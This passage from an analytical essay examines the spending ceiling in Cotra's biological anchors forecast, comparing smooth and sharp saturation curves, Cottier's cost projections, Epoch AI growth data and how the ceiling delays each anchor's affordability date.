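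In 2025 the ceiling is 243 times the starting level of spending, a gap of about 7.9 doublings. If the ceiling stayed fixed, spending that doubled every two years would reach it in just under 16 years. Because the ceiling also rises, closing each doubling of the gap takes about 2.2 years, and spending reaches the ceiling after a little over 17 years.

### Why a smooth curve has no single date

Cotra's schedule levels off gradually. Shah describes her trends as "logistic curves in log space". On a chart where each step up the vertical axis multiplies spending by ten, steady doubling is a straight line, and a logistic curve follows that line at first and then flattens toward a maximum. The curve gets closer to the maximum every year but never reaches it, so the year of saturation depends on how close to the maximum a forecaster counts as saturated.

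The simple formula that puts spending at about $120 billion in 2040 has this shape, with E for the doubling curve and C for the ceiling:

1/S = 1/E + 1/C

If the ceiling were fixed, this would be almost exactly the standard logistic curve. The table illustrates it with a doubling time of two years and compares it with the version that has a sharp corner.

| Year | Sharp corner | Smooth curve | Smooth curve as a share of the ceiling | Yearly growth of the smooth curve |
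|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $5.5 billion | 2% | 41% |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $29 billion | 9% | 37% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $122 billion | 32% | 28% |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $308 billion | 70% | 13% |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $468 billion | 92% | 6% |
| 2060 | $685 billion | $682 billion | 99.6% | 3% |

The smooth curve reaches half the ceiling in 2042, the year of the sharp corner. It reaches 90% in 2049 and 99% in 2056. Any of these years is a defensible saturation date. In 2035, the year Cottier named, spending on this curve is still growing almost as fast as in 2025.

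Shah's phrase also fits a curve that bends much earlier, in which the logarithm of spending levels off. On this curve, the gap between spending growth and GDP's 3% growth shrinks in proportion to the number of doublings left. The gap halves around 2037, when four of the original eight doublings remain, which is closer to Cottier's reading. But spending doesn't reach half the ceiling until about 2061 or 90% until the 2090s, and it is only $38 billion in 2040. Cotra aimed for $100 billion in 2040, so the formula in the table is more likely to match what she intended.

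There is also an economic reason to expect spending to level off gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Expanding it a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, or several percent of world output, and nobody knows how much a model would gain from it. When OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If investors became more cautious with each increase, spending growth would slow well before spending reached a limit. These sums are for hardware that serves many runs, so they don't show the limit for a single run.

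### What moves the date

The next table changes one input at a time in the version with a sharp corner, starting from a doubling time of two years.

| Change | Spending meets the ceiling in | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | – |
| Starting level of $100 million | 2049 | 7 years later |
| Starting level of $395 million, the cost of Grok 4 | 2045 | 3 years later |
| Ceiling of 2% of GDP | 2044 | 2 years later |
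| Ceiling of 0.5% of GDP | 2040 | 2 years earlier |
| Ceiling of 1% of world output | 2046 | 4 years later |
| Doubling time of 2.5 years | 2047 | 5 years later |
| Doubling time of 1.5 years | 2037 | 5 years earlier |
| GDP growth of 2% | 2041 | 8 months earlier |
| GDP growth of 4% | 2043 | 8 months later |

The date when spending reaches its ceiling depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the starting level, so it would stay the same if Cotra had set both 2.5 times too high. This makes the date less sensitive to the figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo than it might seem. Different project totals and all-in ratios give ceilings from 0.17% to 2.5% of GDP, but dates only from 2036 to 2045.

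If the doubling time is 25% longer, spending takes about 28% longer to reach the ceiling, because the ceiling rises further in the meantime. The half-year difference between the doubling times in the draft and the spreadsheet therefore changes the date when spending reaches the ceiling more than doubling or halving the ceiling would.

Under the superforecasters' inputs, spending stays below the ceiling for the rest of this century, so it doesn't matter whether the limit is 1% of GDP or 5%. If the largest run costs $35 million at the end of 2024 and spending doubles every 8.4 years, the largest run of 2100 costs about $17 billion, when the ceiling is $2.2 trillion. Spending doesn't reach the ceiling until around 2190. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasts, which starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years, doesn't reach it until the 2130s.

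### Cottier's projections from past costs

Cottier projected a date from the past costs of AI systems instead of from company finances. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The trend was 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 3.1) for all 124 systems in his data and 0.2 a year (a factor of 1.6) for the large-scale ones.

He took the 1% limit from Cotra but fixed it at $233 billion, which was 1% of American GDP in 2021. To find the year when spending would reach the limit, he divided the remaining orders of magnitude by the yearly growth and added the result to the starting year. He estimated that Minerva, a Google language model from mid-2022, cost $3.27 million to train, which is 4.86 orders of magnitude below the limit. At 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, spending would reach the limit in about ten years.

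| Projection | Starting cost | Growth in orders of magnitude a year | Year that cost passes $233 billion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Cottier's own judgement | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| His judgement after deferring to others | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |
| Trend for large-scale systems | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |

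Simple arithmetic gives 2035 and 2039 for the two judgement-based rows. Cottier ran those rows as simulations and suspected that the method accounted for the extra year in his results. The intervals are also rough, because he used only the two ends of the distribution of growth rates. When he put the whole distribution into the simulation, he got nonsensical results, including predictions of 100 years.

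Keeping the ceiling fixed makes little difference to when spending reaches it. If the ceiling had grown 3% a year from 2021, spending would reach it less than two years later in all four projections, because spending grows much faster than the economy in each of them.

The 2040 date is only two years from the reconstructed 2042, but it isn't very independent support for Cotra's schedule, because two of the figures behind it, the growth rate and the ceiling, owe something to her draft. Cottier first blended his two measured trends into a rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, which would bring a $200 billion run by 2035. He thought such a run was more than 10% likely by then but not more than 50%, so he wanted a slower rate. He was also influenced by Cotra's argument that growth would slow after 2025, and he found it implausible that a run would cost as much as US GDP. He cut the rate by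 a quarter, to 0.3, for his own judgement. Then he cut the original rate by half, to 0.2, to give more weight to Cotra, and he called the size of this second cut entirely a matter of intuition.

*AI and Compute*, a CSET paper by Lohn and Musser, extends OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling without any such cut. In its projection, one model costs as much as US GDP by June 2026 if computing prices stay the same, and by May 2027 even if FLOP per dollar doubles every two years. Spending would have passed 1% of GDP about two years earlier, around the end of 2024. The most expensive run of that year was probably GPT-4.5, on which OpenAI spent about $400 million, several hundred times less than 1% of GDP.

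### What later cost data did to the growth rates

Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of the leading runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a rate between Cottier's two trends. *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a research summary, gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.38 a year, with a range of 0.30 to 0.49.

The trend for large-scale systems did badly, though Cottier had thought it the better guide to the long-term limits on cost. It predicted that a large-scale run at the beginning of 2030 would cost about $80 million, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. Google's Gemini Ultra had already cost an estimated $191 million by 2024.

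His blended rate of 0.39, before he adjusted it, nearly matches the later figure of 0.38. He would have predicted the next few years more accurately by relying on the data alone than by deferring to Cotra. But he was looking for a constant rate that would hold until spending reached its limit, and he expected faster growth over some periods of two to five years. A few years at 0.38 are therefore consistent with an average of 0.2 over two decades.

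Starting from Grok 4, growth of 2.4 times a year would take spending to the ceiling of 1% of GDP, which itself rises, in about 2033. The ends of the interval for that growth rate, 2.0 and 3.1 times a year, give 2035 and 2031. If runs stop getting longer and cost grows only with spending on chips, at 1.7 times a year, the date is 2038. With Cotra's two-year doubling from the same start, it is 2045. A year after Grok 4, the record for spending on a training run had barely risen, which already adds a year to the earlier dates. The saturation date depends far more on whether fast growth resumes than on the ceiling.

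### What drives growth after saturation

Before saturation, spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years, so the computation that the biggest spender can buy grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, doubling every 13 months. After saturation, spending grows only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year, so computation grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, doubling every 27 months. Rising spending accounts for more than half of the growth in computation before saturation and about a tenth afterwards. In the reconstruction, spending rises about 400-fold in the 17 years to 2042 and then only 5.5-fold in the 58 years to 2100.

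Further computation must therefore come mainly from cheaper hardware. Better algorithms also help by lowering the requirement. The next table shows how much the ceiling delays the date when the biggest spender can afford each anchor's median requirement. The medians come from Epoch AI's summary of the draft. The calculation assumes the sharp corner, the template's hardware prices, and a requirement that halves every three years from 2025 without limit.

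| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Affordable with the ceiling | Affordable with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 2039 | 2039 |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 2042 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2048 | 2046 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 2059 | 2053 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2076 | 2063 |

The ceiling makes no difference to the three cheapest anchors, because they become affordable before spending reaches it. It delays the medium-horizon anchor by about two years, the long-horizon anchor by six and the evolution anchor by more than twelve. Cotra put more than half of her probability on these last three. She needed a ceiling because, without one, spending on a single run would have to reach nearly $700 trillion for the evolution anchor, about nine times American GDP in that year.

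Cotra's probability estimates also rise more slowly as spending growth slows. With her best-guess inputs, as Hadshar reports them, the probability that a transformative model is affordable rises from about 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, or nearly two percentage points a year, and then to 78% in 2100, about a third as fast. Slower spending growth is one cause. Cotra also expected hardware and algorithms to stop improving at some point, and she reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case no amount of spending in the model is enough.

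The template also caps hardware at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 2025 value. If prices kept halving every 2.5 years, hardware would reach that cap in 2078. Spending is capped at $2.2 trillion in 2100, which at that price would buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, the most any developer in the model can afford before the forecast ends. The median requirement is about five times larger for the long-horizon anchor and about 45,000 times larger for the evolution anchor, so reaching either one depends on better algorithms. Cotra limited the improvement from algorithms to between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. With a 10,000-fold limit, the evolution median would stay out of reach for the whole century.

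If algorithms keep improving as quickly as they have since 2020, the ceiling may never matter. Astral Codex Ten puts that progress at a factor of three a year, while Cotra assumed about 1.3. When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030. Even if the cost of a run grows 2.4 times a year, it won't reach 1% of GDP by then.

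Longer timelines depend most on hardware prices after spending saturates, which is when Cotra trusted her price forecast least. She wrote that it felt most solid until about 2040 and after that "substantially more murky and likely incorrect". By then, the improvements she could name in advance would be over. She expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about six times within five to ten years, with a factor of three from spending less on moving data around and a factor of two from less precise arithmetic. For later decades she relied on technologies that might replace or extend today's silicon chips, such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and quantum computing.

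The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years. If they are right and Cotra is right about the spending ceiling, the largest affordable training run will double in size every 3.5 years after spending reaches that ceiling, instead of every 2.25 years.
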